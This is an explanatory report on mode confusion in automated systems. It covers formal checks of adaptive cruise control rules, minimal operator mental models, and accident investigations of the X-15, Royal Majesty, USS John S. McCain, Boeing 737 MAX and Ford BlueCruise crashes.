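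| Consistent behaviour | *m*₁ = *m*₂ ∧ *u*₁ = *u*₂ ∧ *e*₁ = *e*₂ ∧ *v̂*₁ = *v̂*₂ → *m*₁′ = *m*₂′ | The mode, the driver's input, the surroundings and the visible variables settle the next mode | The hidden variables as well as the surroundings |
| Operator authority | *m*₁ = *m*₂ ∧ *u*₁ = *u*₂ ≠ nil → *m*₁′ = *m*₂′ | The mode and the driver's input alone settle the next mode | The hidden variables and the surroundings, to know what a command will do |

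Suppose the driver of the example car presses the hands-free button while cruise control is on. If this starts hands-free mode on mapped motorways and hands-on steering elsewhere, operator authority fails, because the same press in the same mode has different results. Consistent behaviour can still hold, because a driver who knows which roads are mapped can predict the result. If the result also depends on an internal score for camera image quality that the display does not show, consistent behaviour fails too, although an engineer who could read the score could still predict the result. If the result can vary even with the same score on the same road, determinism also fails, and nobody can predict it.

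Operator authority implies consistent behaviour, which in turn implies determinism, so operator authority is the strongest of the three properties and determinism the weakest. Byrnes and Sturton consider a failure of determinism the most serious, because they doubt that any interface could make a nondeterministic system usable. If operator authority holds, a good interface may be enough to make the system usable.

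This ordering has a gap because operator authority applies only when the driver does something. A system can satisfy it and still change mode unpredictably while the driver does nothing. Requiring all mode changes to be direct closes the gap. If the mode never changes without the driver's input, two copies of the system that start in the same mode will stay in it until the driver acts, so a system with both properties always has consistent behaviour.

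The three ordered properties also take the current mode as given, but an operator may not know it. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a case from Degani's own driving. On a rainy night, Degani set the cruise control to 40 mph, later overrode it with the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. At the motorway exit, Degani forgot that cruise control was still engaged and let the car slow down. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into an intersection that happened to be empty.

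The car had no indicator for cruise control, and its switches were in the same position whether the system was engaged or just on. So even a driver who knew every rule had to remember what they had done ten miles earlier to predict what would happen after they released the accelerator. Andre and Degani argue that a display should make it unnecessary to remember this.

### Waiting behind a stopped van

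Byrnes and Sturton applied the four properties to ISO 15622:2018, an international standard for adaptive cruise control. They modeled the type of system that can bring a car to a complete stop, and their model has seven modes. In Speed Control, the car keeps the driver's chosen speed, and in Following, it keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The system enters Hold when the car has stopped behind a stationary vehicle, and Override when the driver presses the accelerator. In Standby, cruise control is switched on but is not controlling the speed. The remaining modes are Off and Error.

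When the car enters Hold, a timer starts. If the vehicle ahead moves off before the timer runs out, the car returns to Following. Otherwise, it moves to Standby. Suppose the car has stopped behind a van and the car's driver does not know about the timer.

| Event | Mode of the car | Mode in the driver's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| The car follows the van | Following | Following |
| The van stops, and the car stops behind it | Hold | Hold |
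| The timer runs out | Standby | Hold |
| The van moves off | Standby | Following |
| The driver taps the accelerator to get going | Standby | Override |
| The driver releases the accelerator | Standby | Following |
| The van brakes | Standby, so the car does not brake | Following, so the driver expects the car to brake |

The two state machines stop matching when the timer runs out, with no visible sign because both vehicles are standing still. The driver's first clue is that the car fails to follow the van, but a slow start would look the same. Once the driver taps the accelerator, the car moves as expected and that clue disappears, though the mistake becomes dangerous only when the van brakes.

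The switch from Hold to Standby violates the requirement that all mode changes be direct, because the driver did nothing to cause it. It also violates consistent behaviour, since two cars can both be in Hold at zero speed behind stationary vans, and one will switch first because its timer started earlier. The switch is still deterministic, because the timer determines when it happens. Operator authority doesn't apply, because the driver gave no input.

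### What the 62 dangerous cases mean

The full analysis has three phases. In the first, a model checker searches the rules for a violation, sets it aside and searches again until it finds no more. The model is finite, so the search must end, and the resulting list of violations is complete for that model.

The second phase describes what an ideal driver would do, given their goal, the behaviour of the vehicle ahead and the mode they believe the car is in. For instance, if the vehicle ahead slows, a driver who believes the car is in Following does nothing, while a driver who believes it is in Standby brakes.

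In the third phase, a second program checks whether a mistaken belief could lead to a crash. It covers eight scenarios, in which the driver continues straight on or changes lanes, and the vehicles ahead and behind each speed up or slow down. For each scenario, the program compares the set of starting conditions from which a driver with the right belief avoids a crash to the set from which a mistaken driver avoids one. If the mistake makes the safe set any smaller, Byrnes and Sturton classify the violation as dangerous.

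Of the 116 violations found, 62 were potentially dangerous. There were 46 violations of determinism (24 potentially dangerous), 38 of consistent behaviour (12), 24 of "direct mode changes only" (18) and 8 of operator authority (all 8).

All the dangerous cases came from seven ambiguities. Some were omissions in the standard. For example, it does not specify whether the car should go to Standby or to Following if the driver presses the cancel button just as the vehicle ahead slows down. For four of the ambiguities, Byrnes and Sturton propose clearer rules, such as giving priority to system errors, then the driver's commands, then everything else. For the other three, including the timer in Hold, they suggest that the display should show the driver when the mode changes.

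When a standard omits something, each manufacturer has to decide how to handle it, and the finished car may still be quite predictable. But manufacturers can decide differently, so a driver who changes cars may rely on a rule that no longer applies.

The number 62 also depends heavily on the idealised driver, who always acts correctly on their beliefs and always notices and corrects a mistake after 1.5 seconds. Byrnes and Sturton took this delay from earlier experiments on drivers taking over from automation. Real operators can be much slower, as some of Sarter and Woods's pilots were, so some of the 54 violations outside the dangerous group might be dangerous with a slower driver.

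The idealised driver also never looks at a phone, never misunderstands what a mode does, and doesn't share real operators' tendency to see only what fits their existing beliefs.

Other assumptions could make the number too high. The vehicles start only 4.5 metres apart, at speeds of up to 40 metres per second (about 90 mph), which is fast enough to cover that gap in about a tenth of a second. The test also requires only one starting condition to become unsafe, however unusual that condition is. The result is best read as a list of places where confusion could cause a crash, and it does not indicate how often that would happen. Byrnes and Sturton did not test whether real drivers become confused at these points.

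The driver model can in principle be more realistic. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) models drivers in a convoy whose reactions slow as they tire. Shaikh and Krishnan took reaction times for different controls from published experiments, but had no data on how terrain and fatigue combine, so they let the model checker try several possible formulas. If the convoy stays safe under all of them, the choice of formula doesn't matter. However, they did not validate their driver model. Their program can show that a design is unsafe under the stated assumptions, but it checks only a limited number of steps, so if it finds no problem, that result holds only for those steps.

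### The smallest mental model that is enough

Byrnes and Sturton examine the system to see whether anyone could predict its behavior. Related work calculates how much an operator would need to know to control the system.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann did the foundational work. Like Rushby, they use a model of the machine and a model of the user, but they keep the two separate and search for three kinds of problem. The machine may be in a different mode from the one the user thinks it is in, it may be able to change in a way that the user's model lacks, or the user may expect an option that the machine doesn't offer. They also developed a method for generating the display and the user manual's contents from the model of the machine.

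One of their examples is a large vehicle's semi-automatic gearbox, which has eight internal states and a lever with three levels (low, medium and high). The gears within each level shift automatically, and the driver can hear them shift. Pushing the lever up from low usually leads to medium, but from third gear it leads straight to high. A driver who thinks of the gearbox as three levels cannot predict which level a push up from low will lead to.

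Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, calculate the smallest mental model that avoids this problem. They require "full control", which means that at every moment the operator knows exactly which commands the machine accepts and is prepared for every visible change it can make by itself. If *A*ᶜ is the set of available commands and *A*ᵒ the set of possible observations, the two conditions are *A*ᶜ(mental state) = *A*ᶜ(machine state) and *A*ᵒ(machine state) ⊆ *A*ᵒ(mental state).

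The calculation starts by grouping together all the machine's states that accept the same commands. For the gearbox, this gives three groups, one for each level. It then splits any group whose members respond differently to the same action:

1. In the low level, pushing the lever up from third gear leads to high, while from first or second gear it leads to medium. Third gear therefore needs a group of its own.
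2. Shifting up from second gear now leads into that new group, while shifting up from first gear doesn't. First and second gear must therefore separate as well.
3. The medium and high levels need no splitting.

The smallest sufficient mental model has five states instead of eight. The driver must track the exact gear in the low level, by listening to the engine or looking at an indicator, but can ignore it in the other two levels.

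Combéfis and Pecheur also modelled an air conditioner from its user manual and reduced the model from 154 states to 27. The user can ignore the fan speed, for example, but has to know the set temperature, because the buttons for raising and lowering it are disabled at the ends of the range. If the buttons could still be pressed there but had no effect, the user could ignore the temperature too. A small design change can therefore reduce what an operator needs to know.

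For some machines, no mental model is enough, because the same visible history can lead to states that accept different commands, and even a perfectly attentive operator could not tell those states apart. A later method in *Learning system abstractions for human operators* (2011), by Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, produces an example of the problem in such cases, which helps a designer find the cause. In *Automatic Detection of Potential Automation Surprises for ADEPT Models* (2016), Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur added this kind of analysis to a tool for designing interfaces quickly.

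The size of the smallest adequate model is a rough measure of how demanding a system is. Rushby had already suggested that a system may be too complex for people to operate reliably if even this model needs many states. The measure is only rough because some states are easier to remember than others. For example, a temperature setting with five values adds several states to the model without adding much difficulty.

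Even the smallest model may also be too much to learn at once. Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur (2015) point out in *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis* that full control requires an operator to learn every feature before starting work. They divide the model into smaller tasks that an operator can learn one after another. Car owners usually learn this way already, but nobody has arranged the features so that drivers can safely ignore the ones they haven't learned.

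### Learned behaviour and configurations made at run time

All these methods need a finite, written description of the system. Engineers have one, or could write one, for the example car's mode rules. But software that learned to drive from examples has no such list of states and rules to copy.

Engineers can still check the written rules that surround the learned part. Rushby's autopilot model replaces the aircraft's altitude with an event called "near", which can happen at any time. A model of the example car could likewise allow the event "left lane line lost" at any time, without describing how the camera software recognises lines. Some sequences in such a model could never happen on a road, so some of the surprises it produces will be false alarms. But if the model includes everything the car can do and produces no surprises, the real car's mode rules will not produce that kind of surprise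 either.

This would cover changes of mode, but not changes in how the car drives within a mode. When the example car's following gap drifts, the mode stays the same and all four properties still hold. An engineer could divide the gap into bands and treat each band as a separate mode. The drift would then show up as an indirect mode change, but someone would have to choose the bands and decide which of the car's many other parameters to divide in the same way.

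Problems caused by a software update are easier to find if the manufacturer has a model of each version. Rushby suggests checking pilots' mental model of one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against another, such as the A340, to find where their training should concentrate. A manufacturer could do the same with the old and new versions of a car's software to list the situations in which the update would make an experienced driver's expectations wrong.

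Checking configurations before sale is manageable if the system chooses them at run time from a fixed list. Ten functions that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give about a million. Rushby reported in 2002 that model checkers routinely examined tens of millions of states, although each combination would have many states of its own. Systems that compose new configurations as they run have no such list to check.

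The vehicle itself could then run the check. Bredereke and Lankenau treat the user's mental model as a specification for the machine, which must never do what the model rules out and must always do what the model guarantees. A managing system could test each new configuration against this specification and, if the configuration fails, either reject it or inform the driver before adopting it.

Bredereke and Lankenau applied their approach to a robotic wheelchair, not to software that composes its own configurations. Using the approach in a car would require a description of what the driver believes. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that such a description is difficult and expensive to extract from an individual, and that it soon goes out of date as the person learns and forgets.

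## Which aircraft and ship accidents followed an unnoticed change of state?

A model checker can find places where a design might mislead an operator, and accident reports describe designs that did mislead one. The four cases below have evidence besides the accident itself of what the crew believed or could have known, such as recorded control inputs, testimony or manuals, so they are less open to the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticise.

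### The X-15: one needle with two meanings

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that dropped from beneath a bomber, climbed to the edge of space and glided back to land. On 15 November 1967, one of the three aircraft broke up during its descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. That aircraft was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident that killed the crew of a vehicle with such a system.

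The system was an early attempt to handle large changes in how strongly the tail surfaces affected the aircraft. *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (NASA Flight Research Center, 1971) reports that the pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost nothing to about 1,890 pounds per square foot over the X-15's flights. Near the top of a flight, the tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, so small thrusters turned the aircraft instead. On the way down, a tail movement that had almost no effect a minute earlier could pitch the nose violently.

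The gain, which determines how far the tail moves to correct a given error, had to change. The adaptive system raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, then lowered it a little, and kept adjusting it this way throughout the flight without requiring the pilot to do anything.

The cockpit display also had modes. A needle on the attitude indicator normally showed sideslip, the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. A switch made it show roll, the tilt of the wings, for experiments that required precise pointing, and it was showing roll on Adams's flight.

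*That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (The Aviationist, 2017) reports that an electrical disturbance during the climb made the X-15 harder to control, and that its heading began to drift. Shortly after the aircraft peaked at 266,000 feet, the pilot, Adams, took direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick and continued a pointing task. The accident board concluded that he had gone back to reading the needle as sideslip. The needle was actually showing roll, so turning the nose to correct it pushed the aircraft further off its heading.

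The ball behind the needle also showed heading, but the control room had no heading display. At 10:33:25 the flight controller told Adams that the aircraft was a little high but in good shape. Fourteen seconds later Adams reported that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he reported that it was in a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin after about half a minute, upside down and diving at nearly five times the speed of sound. Adams might still have been able to roll upright and pull out, but the control system's gain was still high, as thin air required, and the air was thickening quickly. About seven seconds after the spin ended, the aircraft began to pitch up and down. The tail could not move fast enough to keep up with the system's commands, so each correction came late, overshot and led to another in the opposite direction. This self-sustaining oscillation is called a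 limit cycle. The system should have lowered the gain in the denser air, but the oscillation prevented this. The forces passed 15 g and broke the aircraft apart. By then they had incapacitated Adams, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA analysis.

The board blamed the misread display for the spin and the excessive gain for the break-up. It also thought that distraction and vertigo might have contributed to the pilot's mistake. Other X-15 pilots had experienced vertigo, and Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* suggests that Adams may have played his down, since no pilot wanted to be barred from flying. A photo caption in Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", meaning one that worked in the conditions its designers expected but not in the dive that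 followed the spin.

Adams made the simplest of the three errors, a false belief about which mode was active. It was a display mode and had not changed by itself, so the mistake resembles Degani's forgotten cruise control more than an indirect mode change. The evidence is circumstantial because Adams could not confirm it, but the thruster inputs make sense if he was reading roll as sideslip. A pilot who knew what the needle showed would probably have held the heading and never entered the spin. Awareness would have helped much less afterwards, since Adams would have had only seconds to realise that the gain was too high and correct it.

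### Royal Majesty: 33 hours on estimated positions

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 and later ran aground with 1,509 people on board. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage from logs, testimony and equipment tests.

An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna began to separate at its connector, and by 13:12 the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. It switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot then stopped correcting for wind and current.

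The receiver signaled the change by chirping for one second and displaying "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would read this mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank or unchanging positions, so it did not program the autopilot to check for the mark. The main console therefore continued to show the ship on its track.

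The autopilot should have detected the error, because it calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log. They gave almost identical positions, so the alarm never sounded.

The officers believed they were following satellite positions. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the chart always matched the console. They had also learned to rely on the alarm, because earlier losses of the satellite signal had lasted only a few minutes and had usually set it off and made the radar map jump about. The NTSB suggests that the officers had begun to treat the alarm, a backup, as their main indication that something was wrong, and had stopped looking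 for the letters.

On the second evening the officers had several chances to discover the mistake:

- At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun prevented a visual check, but the chief officer told the master that the ship had passed the right buoy.
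- From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes normally can't see.
- At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship at a position about 16 miles west of the lanes. The call did not sound urgent, and nobody on the Royal Majesty is known to have answered it.
- The second officer, who had taken over the watch at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master otherwise, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
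- Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing.

At 22:25 the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Based on the times in the ship's log, the crew had failed to notice the change for about 33 hours, although the NTSB wrote that it was more than 34.

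The NTSB's probable cause lists the officers' overreliance on the automation first, along with inadequate training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The officers were also wrong about the mode. They testified that they knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen the letters before, so they had probably just not looked. They trusted the map because they were wrong about the mode, and kept trusting it despite so much contrary evidence because they relied too heavily on the automation.

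Fatigue was not a factor, according to the NTSB. The second officer had slept about seven hours after the previous watch and napped two more before the last one. Maintenance and equipment settings mattered. The antenna cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it. The depth alarm was on its harbour setting of zero metres. The usual setting of three metres would have given up to 40 minutes' warning. The installer had also left the receiver's connection for an external alarm unused.

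Awareness alone would almost certainly have prevented the grounding. The ship had a second radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the officers could have switched the autopilot to it at any time. Ordinary watchkeeping could also have saved the ship, even if nobody had noticed the letters. The chief officer testified to comparing the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the error by then, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been making deliberate cross-checks.

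### USS John S. McCain: steering from the wrong console

The crew of the USS John S. McCain had about three minutes to understand what had happened to their controls. The US Navy destroyer was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the busy Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. Sailors could steer the ship from several stations, including the helm on the bridge, the neighbouring lee helm, and a compartment called aft steering.

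At 04:36 the commanding officer ordered the steering into backup manual mode. In this mode any station can take over the steering without the controlling station's agreement, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau. The helmsman was then controlling both the rudder and the throttles. At about 05:19 the commanding officer saw the helmsman struggling to do both and ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles.

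The order was to transfer only the throttles to the lee helm, but the steering moved there too. The transfer also uncoupled the port and starboard throttles, which until then had moved together.

| Time | What the controls did | What the bridge team apparently believed |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20 | Throttle control began to move to the lee helm, and steering soon followed | Only the throttles were moving |
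| 05:21 | The helm no longer controlled the rudder, and the ship began to turn left | The steering had failed |
| 05:22 | The lee helmsman slowed the port propeller while the starboard one kept its speed, so the ship turned faster | Both propellers were slowing |
| 05:23 | Aft steering took control twice within 17 seconds, and the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left | It was unclear which station had control |
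| 05:24 | The tanker struck the destroyer's left side | |

The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains that the helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to counter the current. Once steering control moved away from the helmsman's console, nobody was applying that correction. The helmsman accurately reported a loss of steering at that console, but the crew took this to mean that the steering had broken down, and no one on the bridge checked whether it had. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

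The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. The full findings, which appear in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, state that the steering system never malfunctioned, that the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely, and that the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations.

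It is still unclear who transferred the steering. The NTSB thought that someone at the lee helm had probably taken it unintentionally, but both people involved said they had been transferring the throttles. Such a transfer is an unintended side effect in Leveson and colleagues' list of design flaws. It left the crew with much the same problem as an adaptation would, although it was not one.

The main error was again a false belief about the current state, in this case about which station controlled the steering. This error was harder to correct because the crew also misunderstood the emergency override button on the bridge. Pressing it would have restored control of the steering and probably prevented the collision, according to the findings that PassageMaker reprints. Paradies (2019), a safety consultant's account of the accident, describes what the crew thought the button did. The helmsman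 believed that it passed control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the ship's navigation, believed that it only selected manual mode, and thought pressing it was unnecessary because manual mode already seemed to be on.

Poor training helps to explain both errors. Several sailors at the controls were on loan from another ship, and the Naval Safety Command notes that the lee helmsman had come from one with a very different console. Fatigue also contributed, and the NTSB found that it was acute among the bridge crew, particularly the lee helmsman. The commanding officer had put off calling up a larger, more specialised team until 06:00 so that the crew could rest, although three officers had pointed out that this was against Navy policy. The order to rearrange the controls also came when other ships were close, which left little room to recover from a mistake.

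Knowing which station controlled the steering would probably have been enough to prevent this collision, because the rudder and engines still worked. Even a minute after the helmsman's report, someone who understood the situation could have steered from the lee helm and matched the throttles. But it was unrealistic to expect tired people to work this out on an unfamiliar console within three minutes. WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain* reports that the NTSB recommended using the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. These modes do not let one station take the steering unilaterally, so this remedy depends less on the crew's alertness.

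### Boeing 737 MAX: a function missing from the manual

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 could not have known about the software that pushed their aircraft's nose down, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing had added this software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the 737 MAX handle more like earlier 737s when its nose was high. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns, which also moved the tail. But if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

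MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018 that sensor was faulty and gave an angle about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning began to shake the captain's control column as the aircraft left Jakarta, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset each push. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

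The cockpit recording shows the pilots treating the problem as unreliable airspeed and searching for that checklist. This is the third error, not knowing that a function exists. No indicator showed that MCAS was active, and nothing in the pilots' training would have led them to look for it. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, describes MCAS as an "undisclosed" system.

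The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew didn't know MCAS existed either, but they landed safely. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they recognised that the tail was moving when it shouldn't and used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves it. However, they left both the continuous stall warning and their use of the switches out of the maintenance log, so neither the engineers nor the next crew learned how serious the fault had been.

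World of Aviation (2019) lists the nine contributing factors that KNKT identified. Besides the missing information about MCAS, they included the reliance on a single sensor, the miscalibration of that sensor during an earlier repair and the incomplete log entry. The alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors was not working. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a malfunction. According to Euronews (2019), the investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond.

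Knowing about MCAS would have given the Lion Air crew a much better chance, because they would have had a reason to try the cutout switches. But the second crash shows that this knowledge did not guarantee survival.

In early November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a faulty sensor could cause repeated tail movements that push the nose down. It told pilots to use the cutout switches and then adjust the tail with a hand-turned wheel. A note added that they could first use the electric trim to relieve the force on the control column. The US aviation regulator made the bulletin's instructions mandatory. The bulletin did not mention MCAS by name, but a separate message to airlines a few days later did.

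On 10 March 2019, the stall warning on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 started immediately after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down twice after the flaps came up. Ethiopia's preliminary report shows that the first officer then suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They had diagnosed the problem correctly within about three minutes of take-off.

However, the tail was still in a position that pushed the nose down, and the engines were still at take-off power. The aircraft soon exceeded its maximum operating speed, where the force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn. The cutout switches had also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. About two and a half minutes later, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up trim movements, so the crew had probably reconnected the motor. Five seconds after the second movement, MCAS pushed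 the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Of the three errors, this crew's difficulty comes closest to misunderstanding how a known function works, though it is not an exact match. They seem to have known what was moving the tail and how to stop it, but they may not have realised how badly the tail's position and the high speed would limit what they could do afterwards. The written instructions did not make this danger clear.

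Investigators disagreed about how much responsibility the crew bore. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, gave one probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS that made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB wanted the report to include the crew's handling of the emergency. It also objected that criticising the lack of documentation was misleading, since Boeing had given all operators the information four months earlier. By contrast, SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the investigation as finding that recovery was impossible without an applicable procedure or appropriate training.

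The NTSB's point about speed is fair, because reducing power earlier might have kept the wheel usable. But receiving a bulletin is very different from practising the procedure, and the crew had to carry it out close to the ground with a stall warning sounding throughout. One bad sensor was enough to set off MCAS, and the two agencies also disagreed about why it had failed. Ethiopia blamed electrical faults in the aircraft, while the NTSB believed a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane.

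Boeing changed the software before the aircraft returned to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree, and it pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots also had to train for the failure in a simulator.

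## What part has lost awareness played in crashes of partly automated cars?

In the best-documented fatal crashes of partly automated cars, the drivers apparently knew the automation was on but were not watching the road. This is overreliance and distraction rather than mode confusion. A driver who knows the mode may still wrongly expect the car to brake, though this error is harder to see.

The most detailed records come from two crashes in 2024, which the NTSB investigated together. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night while using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. The car in San Antonio was travelling at 74.7 mph and the one in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

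### San Antonio: eyes on the navigation screen

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, the Ford was in the centre lane of Interstate 10, where the speed limit was 70 mph. It hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the same lane, killing the Honda's driver. Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the legal limit in Texas.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver further ahead had come upon the Honda suddenly but changed lanes in time.

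A camera in the Ford tracked the driver's gaze and triggered an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the centre screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced back at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the timer, so the monitoring software rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, although the driver had spent four of those five seconds looking at the screen.

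The car had given alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB added up the recorded glances and the time needed to trigger each alert, and calculated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The driver told police at the scene that BlueCruise was on and that they had been following directions to a charging station. The driver said of the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later, the driver told Ford that they had definitely been paying attention to the road. The driver correctly reported that BlueCruise was on but apparently overestimated their own attention, like the participants in the Macquarie simulator study who overrated their awareness.

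According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the driver failed to respond because they were distracted, likely by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to the driver relying too much on the hands-free automation and disengaging from driving. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane.

### Philadelphia: a phone above the steering wheel

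The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the two stopped cars died, one while standing in the road and the other while getting out of the Elantra.

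This time the monitoring software recorded the driver's eyes as facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, and rated the driver as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph taken by the same camera two seconds before impact shows the driver holding a dark object that resembles a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same posture in a similar car. Whenever that driver looked at a phone held there, the software classified the gaze as on the road.

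The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. The driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode and going no more than 64 mph, which was at least 8 mph below its actual speed. "Auto drive" might be a loose name for BlueCruise, or it might mean that the driver thought the car needed no supervision. The NTSB could not ask which was meant because it did not get to interview the driver.

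According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, likely from a phone. The NTSB attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation, as it had in San Antonio, and also to misuse of it. Speeding contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to integrate the car's speed assistance properly with BlueCruise.

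### State changes on the two trips

The NTSB did not find mode confusion in either crash, but the cars had several rules and settings that could mislead a driver about what the automation would do.

| Rule or setting | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free mode gives way to hands-on steering above 80 mph | Car in hands-free mode at about 75 mph | Car in hands-free mode at about 72 mph |
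| Above 65 mph, cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles | In force | In force |
| The driver can switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise | Braking function on | Braking function on |
| The driver can leave speed assistance off and keep using BlueCruise | Unknown | Apparently off |

The 80 mph rule therefore played no direct part in the final moments of either crash. The option to switch off emergency braking played no such part either, since both drivers had left the braking on but it did not activate.

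Ford's data from part of the San Antonio trip give a rare view of how a driver handled changes of mode. They come from a programme that records driving data once a second and periodically sends them to the company. The
 data cover about ten minutes and end five and a half minutes before the crash. During that time, the car switched back and forth between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice, it changed from hands-free mode to hands-on steering and displayed an instruction on the instrument panel to hold the wheel. Both times, it detected the driver's hands within two seconds.

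Those responses are good evidence that the driver noticed the alerts and knew what to do, but they do not show whether the driver knew why the mode had changed. The driver might have obeyed the message without understanding the rule behind it, and obeying would be enough for this kind of change.

A different programme recorded mode changes until six seconds before the crash, but its data do not show whether the car or the driver made each change. Investigators therefore could not count the indirect mode changes on the trip, which a driver is most likely to miss.

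In Philadelphia, BlueCruise was available but not active 113 seconds before the crash. It then turned off, became available again and started in hands-on mode 103 seconds before the crash. Hands-free mode began 86 seconds before the crash, when the car was traveling at 78.1 mph, just under the speed at which that mode ends. It was still active in the last two seconds, so the driver who spoke of "auto drive" was right that some form of automation was on.

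Even the investigators could not fully reconstruct the cars' configurations, because Ford's systems did not record whether speed assistance was on. In Philadelphia, the NTSB concluded from the car's speed that the feature was off. It allows at most 20 mph above the posted limit, or 65 mph in that 45 mph zone, and the Ford was going more than 70.

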